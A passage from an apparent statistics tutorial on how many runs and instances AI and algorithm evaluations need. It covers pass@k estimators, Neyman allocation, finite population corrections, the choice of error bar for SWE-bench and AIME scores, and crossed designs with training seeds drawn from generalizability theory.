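| 0.9 on half the bugs, 0.3 on the other half | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 1 on 60% of the bugs, 0 on the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A tester who knows only the mean and calculates 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99 will be right about only the first of the three agents.

The ranking of two systems can also reverse when each gets several attempts per question. In an example from Wang, model A has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly, while model B always answers half of the questions correctly and never the other half. B has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.1. But if a reliable checker can pick out correct answers, A overtakes B at seven attempts per question and eventually solves every question, while B still solves only half.

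To estimate either quantity without assumptions about how success rates are distributed, the tester needs at least k runs per instance. If the system succeeds in s of r runs, the unbiased estimate of pass@k on that instance is the probability that k runs picked at random from the r would include a success:

1 − C(r − s, k)/C(r, k)

Here C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of r. The corresponding estimate for success on all k attempts is C(s, k)/C(r, k). Substituting the observed rate s/r for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. For example, with one success in five runs, this gives a pass@5 estimate of 0.67, even though the five runs included a success.

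Running each instance more than k times sometimes helps. Suppose the company has 100 runs and wants to estimate the probability that two attempts at a random bug both succeed. For the agent with rates of 0.9 and 0.3, running 50 bugs twice gives a standard error of 0.070, and running 20 bugs five times gives 0.092. For the agent with a rate of 0.6 on every bug, running 50 bugs twice gives 0.068, and running 20 bugs five times gives 0.061. Five runs on a bug contain ten different pairs, so each run contributes more information about pairs, and using fewer bugs loses nothing because this agent's rate is the same on all of them.

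Claims about individual instances need many more repeats. On a bug that the agent fixes half of the time, 25 runs give a standard error of 0.1 for the success rate, and halving that error takes 100 runs. A developer who wants a reliable success rate for every bug therefore has to run the agent many times on each one, because adding more bugs to the test set does not make the estimate for any single bug more precise.

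### Instances with unequal noise

Some instances are noisier than others, and extra runs are more useful where the noise is. This matters most when the target is the fixed-set mean and the tester runs every instance in the set. The choice of instances then adds no error, and the variance of the estimate is

(1/M²) Σ σ_i²/r_i

where σ_i² is the variance between runs on instance i and r_i is the number of runs it gets. For a total of N runs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the variance can't be smaller than (Σσ_i)²/(M²N), and that it reaches this minimum when r_i is proportional to σ_i. Survey statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation. An instance with twice the standard deviation of another should get twice as many runs.

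The rule gives a variance equal to that of an even split multiplied by (average σ_i)² / (average σ_i²). In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.30 on easy bugs and 0.46 on hard ones, so this ratio is 0.144/0.150 = 0.96. The best allocation therefore reduces the variance by only 4% and the standard error by 2%. For pass/fail scores, the standard deviation changes slowly with the success rate, from 0.5 at a rate of 0.5 to 0.3 at a rate of 0.1 or 0.9.

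The gain is much larger when many instances have no noise. If half of the instances always give the same result and the rest are equally noisy, the ratio is one half. The tester can't reach it exactly, because that would mean never running the noise-free instances, and each needs at least one run to get its score. With 100 instances and 1,000 runs, the tester could run 50 of them once and the others 19 times each, and reduce the variance by 47%.

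Language-model benchmarks may well offer gains of this kind, since Zhou and colleagues found that models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. Some of those problems are still noisy, though, since a model with a success rate of 0.9 on a problem passes all five runs 59% of the time.

But the tester doesn't know the σ_i. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025), an earlier version of the *Position* paper, proposes estimating them first. The tester queries the model the same small number of times on every question to estimate each σ_i, then divides the remaining queries among the questions in proportion to the estimates.

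With pass/fail scores and a small first step, this procedure can introduce a serious bias. Suppose an agent fixes every bug with probability 0.9, and the first step runs it twice on each bug. On 82% of bugs the two results agree, so the estimated standard deviation is zero and the bug gets no more runs. Nearly all of those bugs have a recorded success rate of 100%. Only the bugs with one success and one failure get more runs, which bring their averages up from 0.5 towards 0.9. If the tester pools all the runs on each bug, the estimated overall success rate approaches 0.97.

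The tester can avoid the bias by giving every instance at least one run in the second step, averaging the two steps separately, and combining the averages with weights fixed in advance. Each average is then unbiased, but some of the gain is lost because the weights can't adapt to the number of runs. When the possible saving is only 4%, an even split is the better choice. The two-step procedure makes sense when the tester has good reason to expect many instances with little or no noise and the budget allows a first step of more than two or three runs.

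### Choosing the number of runs during the experiment

A tester who needs accurate results on each instance can keep adding runs until the results are accurate enough. Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison*, do this for the difference between two algorithms' expected scores on a single instance. The tester starts with a fixed number of runs of each algorithm and estimates the standard error of the difference. While this error is above a chosen limit, the tester adds one run and estimates it again, up to a maximum number of runs.

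The extra run goes to whichever algorithm has had too few runs for its noise. As with unequal instances, the numbers of runs should be proportional to the standard deviations. If one algorithm has three times the standard deviation of the other, this split needs 20% fewer runs than an equal split to reach the same precision. Campelo and Takahashi also warn that a single limit can waste runs when the scale of the scores differs greatly between instances, and they recommend measuring the difference as a percentage in that case.

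With stopping rules of this kind, the tester may stop too early if the first few results happen to lie close together, because the estimated standard error is then too small. The problem is especially serious for pass/fail scores, where a few identical results give an estimated standard error of zero. The number of initial runs therefore matters as much as the limit on the standard error.

Eftimov and Korošec (2025) use a different criterion for algorithms that minimise a function. After some initial runs on an instance, their method sets aside outliers and measures the skewness of the remaining results (how lopsided they are around their mean). It adds runs until the skewness falls below a threshold. They tested the method on 5,748,000 runs from two collections of algorithms. It estimated the required number of runs correctly in 82% to 95% of cases, depending on the algorithm, and cut the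 total number of runs by about half.

In a follow-up, *Learning to Assess the Reliability of Number-of-Runs Estimation in Stochastic Optimization*, Gjorgjieva, Tuba and Eftimov (2026) report that the estimate was in some cases wrong by 5% to 25%, and that the tester could discover this only by completing all the runs the method was supposed to save. They therefore trained classifiers to recognise unreliable estimates from the results so far, using data from 11 optimisers, each run 50 times on 240 problem instances.

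The classifiers had limited success. Gjorgjieva and colleagues trained them separately for each of 132 combinations of optimiser, outlier method and skewness threshold. They considered a classifier acceptable if it caught more than 80% of the unreliable estimates and still did reasonably well on the reliable ones. Only 64 combinations produced one. For four of the optimisers, two thirds of the combinations produced an acceptable classifier, but for another optimiser only one in 12 did. They attribute this to the small amount of data, since each classifier had only 240 examples for training and testing together.

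The criterion itself is also questionable, because skewness doesn't measure how precisely the mean has been estimated. Results that are symmetrical but widely scattered can pass the check while their average is still very uncertain, and skewed results can fail it indefinitely even if they vary so little that a few runs would have been enough. The standard error measures this uncertainty directly, so Campelo and Takahashi's rule is easier to justify when the goal is to estimate a mean.

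The saving of one half is relative to a fixed, large number of runs on every instance, so if that number is 50, about 25 runs per instance remain. That reduction may be worthwhile for someone studying individual instances. To estimate the mean over a class of instances, a tester with enough instances can save far more runs by running each instance once.

### Three phrasings per question

The advice from Jo and Wilson to query each question at least three times concerns rephrasing, not repeated sampling of the same prompt.

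They have good evidence that phrasing matters. In their first version, they tested seven small language models on eight benchmark tasks, comparing the original wording of each question with up to 20 rephrasings. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, average accuracy on the original wording differed systematically from accuracy across the rephrasings, by as much as 15 percentage points in either direction. The differences were generally smaller for GPT-4.1, the strongest model they tried, reaching about 8 points on a film-recommendation task and somewhat more on difficult science questions.

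Using only the original wording can bias an estimate of average performance across questions and the natural ways of asking them. One random rephrasing per question is enough to remove that bias, provided the rephrasings represent how people really ask. Random variation from phrasing then averages out as the number of questions grows, just as variation between runs does. Suppose the model's accuracy is 0.6 and the correlation between scores on two phrasings of the same question is 0.375. With 300 queries, asking 100 questions in three phrasings each gives a standard error of 0.037, while asking 300 questions in one phrasing each gives 0.028.

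Jo and Wilson recommend at least three phrasings per question so that the tester can estimate the variance between phrasings and obtain accurate confidence intervals. A tester estimating the population mean doesn't need three, because s/√n is as valid with one random phrasing per question as it is with one run per instance. The advice makes more sense for measuring how sensitive the model is to phrasing, which takes at least two phrasings per question.

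A tester who wants both a precise mean and an estimate of sensitivity to phrasing can repeat only some of the questions. Asking 240 questions once and another 20 in three phrasings each takes 300 queries. The standard error of the mean is then 0.030, only slightly above the minimum for 300 queries, and the 20 repeated questions give a rough estimate of the sensitivity.

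## When every instance of a benchmark is already in use

A tester can avoid repeating instances only until every instance has been used. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and AIME'24, a popular mathematical reasoning test from a US school competition, has 30 questions. A tester with a budget of 300 runs on AIME'24 must either stop after 30 or start repeating questions. More repeats keep improving the estimate of the fixed-set mean. They also improve the estimate of the population mean, but its standard error can't fall below a floor that depends on the number of questions.

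### Sampling from a finite set

Suppose the tester picks n of a benchmark's M instances at random, without picking any twice, and runs the system r times on each. The average score then estimates the fixed-set mean with variance

(1 − n/M)σ_B²/n + σ_W²/(nr)

Here σ_B² is the variance of the expected scores within the benchmark, calculated with M − 1 in the denominator. The factor 1 − n/M is the finite population correction from survey statistics. It arises because draws without replacement are not independent. Once the tester has drawn an easy instance, fewer easy ones remain, so the next draw is slightly more likely to be hard. The expected score of each drawn instance has variance σ_B²(1 − 1/M), and any two of them have covariance −σ_B²/M. Adding up the n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and dividing by n² gives the first term:

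[nσ_B²(1 − 1/M) − n(n − 1)σ_B²/M]/n² = (1 − n/M)σ_B²/n

When n = M, this term is zero because the tester has used every instance. The correction makes little difference for small samples, and *A bootstrap analysis for finite populations* (2018) repeats the common advice to apply it when the sample is at least a tenth of the population.

One run per instance is still the best plan for estimating the fixed-set mean until the tester has used the whole benchmark. For a fixed total of N = nr runs, the variance, (1/n − 1/M)σ_B² + σ_W²/N, falls as n rises. Once n reaches M, the variance is σ_W²/(Mr).

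The correction 1 − n/M applies only to the between-instance term. A tester who multiplied all of s²/n by it would report no uncertainty after running every instance once, even though running the benchmark again would probably give a different score. With one run per instance, the correct estimate is (1 − n/M)s²/n + σ̂_W²/M, and the tester needs to run some instances more than once to obtain σ̂_W².

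For the population mean, the benchmark is itself a sample. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which data points to examine, splits the total error in this situation into two parts. One is the distance from the sample average to the mean of the finite set, and the other is the distance from that mean to the population mean. The second part has variance σ_B²/M. When it is added to (1 − n/M)σ_B²/n, the terms in M cancel and leave σ_B²/n, as in the formula for an unlimited supply of instances. With every instance in use, the variance is

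σ_B²/M + σ_W²/(Mr)

The first term does not contain r, so it stays the same however many runs the tester adds.

### A test with 30 questions

Suppose a test has 30 questions and the system has the same variances as the coding agent, σ_B² = 0.09 and σ_W² = 0.15. Call one run on every question a pass. The standard errors are:

| Passes | Total runs | Fixed-set mean | Population mean |
|---|---|---|---|
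| 1 | 30 | 0.071 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.022 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 0.007 | 0.055 |

After ten passes, the tester knows the system's expected score on these 30 questions to within about 0.04 (two standard errors), but its expected score on questions of this kind only to within about 0.12. Another 90 passes would take 2,700 runs and lower the standard error of the second estimate by 0.004. More passes over the same questions can never bring that standard error below √(0.09/30) = 0.055.

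One run on each of 80 questions would give a standard error equal to this floor. In general, repeated runs on M instances can never estimate the population mean more precisely than single runs on M/ρ instances. Even a few new questions are therefore valuable. After the first pass, 39 new questions with one run each would reduce the standard error as much as 270 repeats on the old ones.

If the budget doesn't cover a whole number of passes, the extra runs are still useful. With 45 runs, the tester can run 15 of the 30 questions twice and the rest once, which lowers the standard error for the fixed-set mean from 0.071 to 0.061. The tester should average the runs on each question first and then average over questions, because otherwise the questions with two runs would count double.

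### Which error bar to report

The score of one pass is the fixed-set mean plus the average luck of M runs:

score of pass j = (1/M) Σ_i μ_i + (1/M) Σ_i (Y_ij − μ_i)

The first part is the same in every pass, so the variance between passes is σ_W²/M and contains no information about σ_B². If ten passes give nearly the same score, that score is a precise measure of performance on this benchmark, but a different set of questions could still give a very different score.

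The appropriate standard error depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Question | Standard error | Needs repeated runs? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the expected score on these M instances? | √(σ_W²/(Mr)) | Yes |
| What is the expected score on instances of this kind? | √(σ_B²/M + σ_W²/(Mr)) | No |
| How far might one new pass be from the average of the first r? | √((1 + 1/r)σ_W²/M) | Yes |

After ten passes through the 30-question test, a 95% interval for the fixed-set mean would contain the population mean only about 54% of the time.

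*PhysDesignBench* (2026) gives both kinds of interval for the same data. The benchmark has 26 tasks in which an agent designs components for optical chips. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted every task three times and scored 0.316 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The intervals come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the average. Resampling only the runs gives a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326. Resampling the tasks as well gives an interval of 0.230 to 0.400, about eight times as wide.

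The narrow interval should be slightly wider, because redrawing three runs from the same three in the bootstrap gives only two thirds of the correct variance for the average. Calculating the standard error from the spread of scores on each task gives an interval of about 0.303 to 0.329.

Some testers treat all Mr runs as independent and calculate the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/(Mr)), which is wrong for both targets. For the population mean, this is pseudoreplication and makes the standard error too small. For the fixed-set mean, it makes the standard error too large by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), because it counts lasting differences in difficulty as random variation. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals calculated this way were typically about half as wide as they should be for new problems and twice as wide for the problems in the benchmark.

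*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, reports two sessions in which the baseline agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times. It succeeded in 103 of the 512 runs in the first session and 97 in the second. Across all eight attempts, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved ten. Because results varied on only the other 35 tasks, the standard error of a session's score is 1.0 percentage point when the tasks are treated as fixed, compared with 1.75 points from the formula for independent runs. If the score is used to estimate performance on tasks of this kind in general, the standard error is about 3.0 points.

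*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares the calculations in a simulation of 20 tasks, with success probabilities drawn evenly from 0 to 1. With 20 runs per task, the average is 0.48. Its standard error is 0.073 for the population mean, 0.020 for the fixed-set mean, and 0.025 if all 400 runs are treated as independent.

Papers on benchmarks often report only one of the two valid standard errors. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, reports the standard error of the fixed-set mean. *SWE-Proof* (2026) repeated some of its conditions four times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and states that the repetitions "bound run-to-run noise, not variation across instances".

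*AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune machine-learning models, runs some agents only once per task and calculates intervals by resampling the tasks. Like any intervals calculated from single runs, these reflect random variation between runs as well as the choice of tasks, although the paper describes them as reflecting only the choice of tasks. They are therefore suitable for the population mean.

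The best way to calculate the standard error of the fixed-set mean is to estimate σ_W² from the differences between runs on the same instance, as in the pilot experiment. The spread between whole passes gives a much less precise estimate. Even with ten passes, the standard deviation between them is uncertain by about 25%. For a system with the coding agent's variances, comparing two passes task by task over 500 tasks would estimate that standard deviation to within about 4%.

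Not every instance needs repeated runs. When a task has only one valid run, *RecurSciBench* estimates its variance from the average variance of the other tasks in the same scientific field. This works as long as the single-run tasks are about as noisy as the others.

The task-by-task estimate assumes that nothing affects a whole pass at once. If a server fault lowers every score on one day, the passes will differ by more than this estimate predicts.

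### How much resampling can help

Miller advises testers to ask a language model each question several times and use the average as that question's score. This is consistent with the rule of one run per instance, because Miller takes the number of questions as given, and he calls adding questions the simplest way to reduce the variance. He is also estimating the population mean, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of his paper, treats as the quantity of real interest.

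Miller calculates the benefit for the model from his temperature example, with σ_B² = 1/12 and σ_W² = 1/6. Compared with asking each question once, asking it twice reduces the variance by 1/3, four times by 1/2, and six times by 5/9. No number of answers can reduce it by more than 2/3.

In general, r runs per instance reduce the variance by a fraction (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/r), compared with a single pass. In Miller's example ρ is only 1/3, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Zhou and colleagues measured ρ on their 99 programming problems and found a median of 0.744 across 14 models. The reductions in variance are then much smaller:

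| Runs per question | Miller's example | Median model of Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 13% |
| 4 | 50% | 19% |
| 6 | 56% | 21% |
| No limit | 67% | 26% |

Because the standard error is the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition would make the median model's interval only 14% narrower. For the noisiest of the 14 models, the interval would be 23% narrower. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3 and expect repetition to help more at higher temperatures or on benchmarks with more problems of medium difficulty.

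They conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark is to estimate the two variances, which takes only two or three runs per problem. When they estimated ρ from two or three runs on half of the problems, it differed from the value on the other half by about 0.1 on average. Most of that difference came from how they split the problems, since using all five runs reduced it only to 0.08.

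Miller's rule is to choose r so that σ_W²/r is much smaller than σ_B², after which further runs have little effect. If σ_W²/r is a tenth of σ_B², the standard error is within 5% of the limit it approaches as r grows. That takes about 17 runs per question for a system with the coding agent's variances, but only four for the median model of Zhou and colleagues.

For some tests, a tester can eliminate σ_W² without any repeats. If a model answers multiple-choice questions directly, without reasoning first, the tester can use the probability it assigns to the correct option as the score. This probability is the expected score, so calculating it once is as good as averaging an unlimited number of sampled answers. In Miller's example, this method reduces the variance by the full 2/3. It doesn't work when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the probability of the final answer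 then depends on the reasoning the model happened to produce.

### Small mathematics tests

Run-to-run noise is most visible on small benchmarks. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds on AIME'24, AMC'23 (another competition set, with 40 questions) and the 500-problem MATH500. They report that scores on such tests varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. One more correct answer adds 3.3 points on AIME'24 and 2.5 points on AMC'23.

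They call these figures standard deviations, but the largest, 15 points, is too big to be one. The standard deviation of a score on 30 right-or-wrong questions is at most 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points, which occurs when the model has an even chance on every question. The 15 points makes sense as the gap between the best and worst seeds. In their later tests of a larger group of models, most of the standard deviations were between 3 and 8 points on AIME'24, with ten seeds per model, and below 2 points on MATH500, with three.

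Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. Ten is a reasonable number but not a threshold, since the standard error of the fixed-set mean falls in proportion to 1/√r for r seeds. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. Averaging over ten seeds reduces the standard error for these 30 questions to 1.5 points. For questions of this kind in general, the formulas give a standard error of 8.3 points with one seed and 6.9 with ten.

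The same model scored 22.3% on the 30 questions from the 2025 competition. A larger version, with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, fell from 52.3% to 39.0%. These scores are also averages over ten seeds, and the drops are too large to be run-to-run noise. The 2025 questions may have been harder, or developers may have tuned their models to the 2024 ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues favour the second explanation for several models trained by reinforcement learning, whose improvements on AIME'24 did not carry over to AIME'25. In either case, running more seeds on AIME'24 would not have revealed the drop.

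### Ten passes through SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues studied run-to-run noise on a much larger scale. They tested three open-weight models with two agent programs, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, at two temperatures. Each of the 12 configurations ran ten times on each of the 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total.

The gap between a configuration's best and worst passes was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation between passes was 0.7 to 1.8 points. These figures are consistent with each other, since the range of ten draws from a bell curve averages about three standard deviations. The standard deviation is the more useful measure because the range tends to grow with the number of passes.

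Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. For each combination of model and agent program, the standard deviation was at least as high at temperature zero as at the recommended setting. With only ten passes per configuration, though, this isn't good evidence that temperature zero makes scores noisier.

Small differences early in a run can decide its outcome. For example, the model Qwen3-32B tried twice to fix a bug in the web framework Django at temperature zero. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first run looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

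Repeated attempts at the same task often had different outcomes. With R2E-Gym, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of tasks had mixed results. For the models that Zhou and colleagues tested on short programming problems, about 20% of tasks had mixed results. Agents make many decisions in sequence, so there are more points at which the result can change by chance.

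Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many passes a tester needs in order to detect an improvement. If σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the true difference between two agents, each agent needs about

2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ²

passes. With this number, the tester has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the median σ of 1.5 points, it takes nine passes per agent to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point. Because σ measures only run-to-run noise, the calculation is about performance on these 500 tasks. A tester who finds a difference this way still doesn't know whether it would hold on other tasks.

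### Are single runs unsound?

A single run on one task gives a very noisy estimate of the success probability on that task, which is one reason Bjarnason and colleagues call single-run evaluation "methodologically unsound". The benchmark score averages 500 such results, though, so their errors largely cancel. The score from a single pass is an unbiased estimate of the fixed-set mean and, if the tasks are a fair sample, of the population mean. Whether it is precise enough depends on which mean the tester wants to estimate.

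The standard errors for both targets can be calculated from their results. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the success rate was 31.4%, so the variance of a single score is 0.314 × 0.686 = 0.215. The total standard error after one pass is √(0.215/500), or 2.1 points. The standard deviation between passes was 1.0 point, so the choice of tasks accounts for √(2.08² − 1.0²) = 1.8 points. Ten passes reduce the run-to-run part to 0.3 points and leave the rest unchanged. The table gives the results at the recommended temperature, in percentage points:

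| Agent program | Success rate | Fixed-set error, 1 pass | Fixed-set error, 10 passes | Population error, 1 pass | Population error, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.85 |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

This criticism is right for the fixed-set mean. When a developer wants to know whether a new version of an agent solves more of these 500 tasks, the only noise is variation between runs, and only repeated passes can reduce it. A change of 1 or 2 points between two single passes could easily be due to chance.

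Repeating runs on the same tasks does little to improve an estimate of the population mean, which here is how often the nano-agent configuration fixes bugs of this kind. Nine more passes would take 4,500 runs and lower the standard error only from 2.1 to 1.85 points. Running 132 new tasks once each would lower it by the same amount. Repetition helps more with the noisier R2E-Gym configuration, but most of the remaining error still comes from the choice of tasks.

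For the population mean, the problem with common practice is that testers omit the error bar. They can calculate the standard error of 2.1 points from a single pass. With an error that large, a 2-point difference between scores from separate sets of tasks is weak evidence of a real difference. Comparing two agents on the same tasks requires a different calculation, because much of the random variation from the choice of tasks cancels.

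Single passes also make it easier to report a lucky result. If a developer makes ten passes and publishes only the best, the score will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, which is 2.3 points for the R2E-Gym configuration. Publishing the average of all the passes removes this bias for either target.

Some testers care about only one task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied such a case in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each result by the probability that the improved program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. For a typical combination, the standard deviation between runs was 0.0107, more than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst combinations' averages. Here M is 1, so repeated runs are the only way to compare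 the combinations on this task. Averaging 52 runs reduces the standard error to about 0.0015, but the scores don't show how the same agents would do on a different task.

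## Training seeds and other draws shared by every instance

So far, every run has had its own seed, so the effects of chance were independent across runs and averaged out over many of them. But some random draws affect every run in an experiment. Suppose a developer trains a game-playing agent once and tests it on 1,000 maps. All 1,000 scores depend on how well that training run happened to go. If it went badly, the agent will do worse than usual on many of the maps, and testing it on another 1,000 won't show that a second training run would have produced a better agent.

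### Nested and crossed designs

In a nested design, each instance has its own seeds, as when a heuristic solver gets a new seed for every instance. In a crossed design, every instance uses the same seeds. For example, if a developer trains three agents with different seeds and tests each on the same 100 maps, the 300 scores form a grid with a row for each agent and a column for each map. All the scores in a row are affected by the luck of the same training run, and all the scores in a column are affected by the difficulty of the same map.

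A tester could also cross a solver's seeds by using the numbers 1 to 10 on every instance. This usually does little harm, because the same random numbers lead to unrelated searches on different instances. But using fresh seeds for each instance removes the risk and takes no extra computation. A training seed has a much wider effect because it helps determine the agent. Giving every map a fresh training seed would mean training a new agent for every map, and few testers have the computing time for that.

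### A finished model or a training method

The company with the coding agent buys access to one finished model. It won't use another model trained in the same way, so it has no reason to count random variation between training runs as error. Running the agent once on each of 100 bugs gives it a valid standard error.

A researcher who claims that a new training method produces better agents needs to estimate the expected score over training seeds as well as over runs, because other people will apply the method with other seeds and get other agents. Testing one trained agent gives a sample of only one training seed, however many maps the researcher uses.

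### The variance of a crossed design

Suppose the tester trains n_s agents, each with its own training seed, and runs each of them n_r times on each of n_m maps. The score of agent s on map m in run r is

y_smr = μ + a_s + b_m + (ab)_sm + e_smr

Here μ is the method's expected score over all training seeds and maps. The seed effect a_s is how much better or worse than average agent s is across all maps, and the map effect b_m is how much easier or harder map m is for all agents. The interaction (ab)_sm accounts for some maps suiting one agent better than another. The remaining term, e_smr, is the random variation in a single run, such as from the agent's random choice of actions.

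The effects are independent with mean zero, so their variances add. Each a_s enters all n_m n_r scores of its agent. Averaging the whole grid therefore leaves the mean of only n_s seed effects, with variance σ_seed²/n_s. The same counting for the other effects gives

Var(ȳ) = σ_seed²/n_s + σ_map²/n_m + σ_seed×map²/(n_s n_m) + σ_noise²/(n_s n_m n_r)

| Term | Source | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
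| σ_seed²/n_s | some agents are better everywhere | more training runs |
| σ_map²/n_m | some maps are harder for every agent | more maps |
| σ_seed×map²/(n_s n_m) | some maps suit some agents | more training runs or more maps |
| σ_noise²/(n_s n_m n_r) | luck of a single run | more of anything |

This formula applies when the target is the method's mean on new maps. If the target is its mean on these maps only, variation in their difficulty adds no error, so the σ_map²/n_m term drops out.

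For one finished agent, a_s is part of the target, so it does not add to the variance of the estimate. That variance is (σ_map² + σ_seed×map²)/n_m + σ_noise²/(n_m n_r). This has the usual form σ_B²/n + σ_W²/(nr), where σ_B² is the sum of the map and interaction variances.

### Origins in educational testing

The formula comes from generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed to measure how much a test score depends on the particular questions and examiners. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, traces its essentials to technical reports from 1960 and 1961, and its first full treatment to a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam. Generalizability theory splits error by source, such as the questions or the examiners, instead of putting it all into a single random term as older test theory did.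 It calls each source a facet. Researchers estimate the variance components in a "G study", then use them in a "D study" to decide how many questions and examiners the real test needs.

In an example from Brennan's 1992 teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, students write essays on several topics and raters mark them. For one student's average mark, topics correspond to maps and raters to training seeds. The variance components are 0.21 for topics, 0.06 for raters and 0.12 for everything else. If two raters mark the student's essays on all three topics, the error variance is 0.21/3 + 0.06/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.12. Adding more topics would leave the rater term at 0.03.

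Suppose instead that the raters are nested within topics, so that each topic has its own pair. Each essay still gets two marks, but six raters now take part, so the rater term falls from 0.03 to 0.01 and the total variance from 0.12 to 0.10.

The theory also distinguishes random facets from fixed ones. For test instances, this is the distinction between the population mean and the fixed-set mean. If the school would set the same three topics every time, topics are fixed and the error variance in the crossed design falls to 0.05. Similarly, a tester who evaluates one finished model treats the training seed as fixed.

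### Thirty agents on 64 maps

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) estimated all four components for agents that look for a red ball on a small grid. An agent sees only the squares in front of it and has 32 steps to pick up the ball. The experiment trained two agents from each of 30 seeds, one with a memory (an LSTM network) and one without. Every agent played the same 64 test maps, then replayed each map three times with new random choices of actions.

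The agents with memory succeeded on 84.0% of the maps and those without on 58.9%. For the memory-free agents, the components are:

| Component | Estimate | Part of the variance with 30 agents, 64 maps, 1 run |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 0.00011 |
| Map | 0.0911 | 0.00142 |
| Seed × map | 0.0184 | 0.00001 |
| Noise | 0.1313 | 0.00007 |

Noise is the largest component of a single score, but it is spread over 1,920 runs and almost disappears from the average. The map component is spread over only 64 maps and makes up nearly 90% of the variance. Other designs would give the following standard errors for the training method, in percentage points, with one run per agent and map:

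| Agents | Maps | Mean on these maps | Mean on new maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 30 | 64 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

With one agent, the standard error can't fall below √0.0032, or 5.7 points, however many maps the tester adds. The tester can't detect this from the scores alone. Running one agent on 1,000 maps and computing s/√n gives about 1.6 points. That is the correct standard error for the finished agent, but a 95% interval based on it would contain the method's mean only about 40% of the time.

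With 64 maps, the map term alone gives a 95% interval of ±7.4 points for new maps. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take about 140 maps even with an unlimited number of agents, and more with a realistic number.

The same problem affects the gap between the two kinds of agent, though less severely because both play the same maps. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that an interval of ±5 points for the gap requires 21 seeds for a claim about the 64 maps and 178 for one about new maps. By the same formula, doubling the number of maps would reduce the 178 seeds to roughly 30. Testing on more maps would also have added little computing time, since training a memory-free agent took nearly five minutes on a laptop and replaying about 2,200 test episodes took about one minute.

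Partial nesting would have worked even better. If each of the 30 memory-free agents had its own 64 maps, the map component would be spread over 1,920 maps, and the standard error for new maps would fall from 4.0 to 1.5 points with the same number of training and test runs. With this design, 11 agents would be enough for an interval of ±5 points, which no number of agents can reach on 64 shared maps. The design is easy to use when a generator makes maps from random numbers, as in this experiment. When two methods are compared, the two agents in each pair should still play the same maps.

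### How many training seeds each measure needs

The number of training seeds needed also depends on how the tester summarises a run. Reveron-Fonseca compared three measures. One is success on the test maps at the end of training. Another is the area under the learning curve, which averages success over the whole of training. The last is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent "acquired" the task. The table gives the number of seeds that would detect a true gap between the two kinds of agent 80% of the time, with both kinds trained on the same seeds and evaluated once:

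| Measure | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test success | 43 | 11 | 3 |
| Area under learning curve | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Task acquired | 369 | 93 | 24 |

The actual gap was 25.1 points in final success but only 5.8 in the area under the learning curve, so detecting it would take about two seeds with final success and six or seven with the area. The area seems to need the fewest seeds when the gap is set at 5 points for every measure, but a 5-point gap in area is not equivalent to a 5-point gap in final success.

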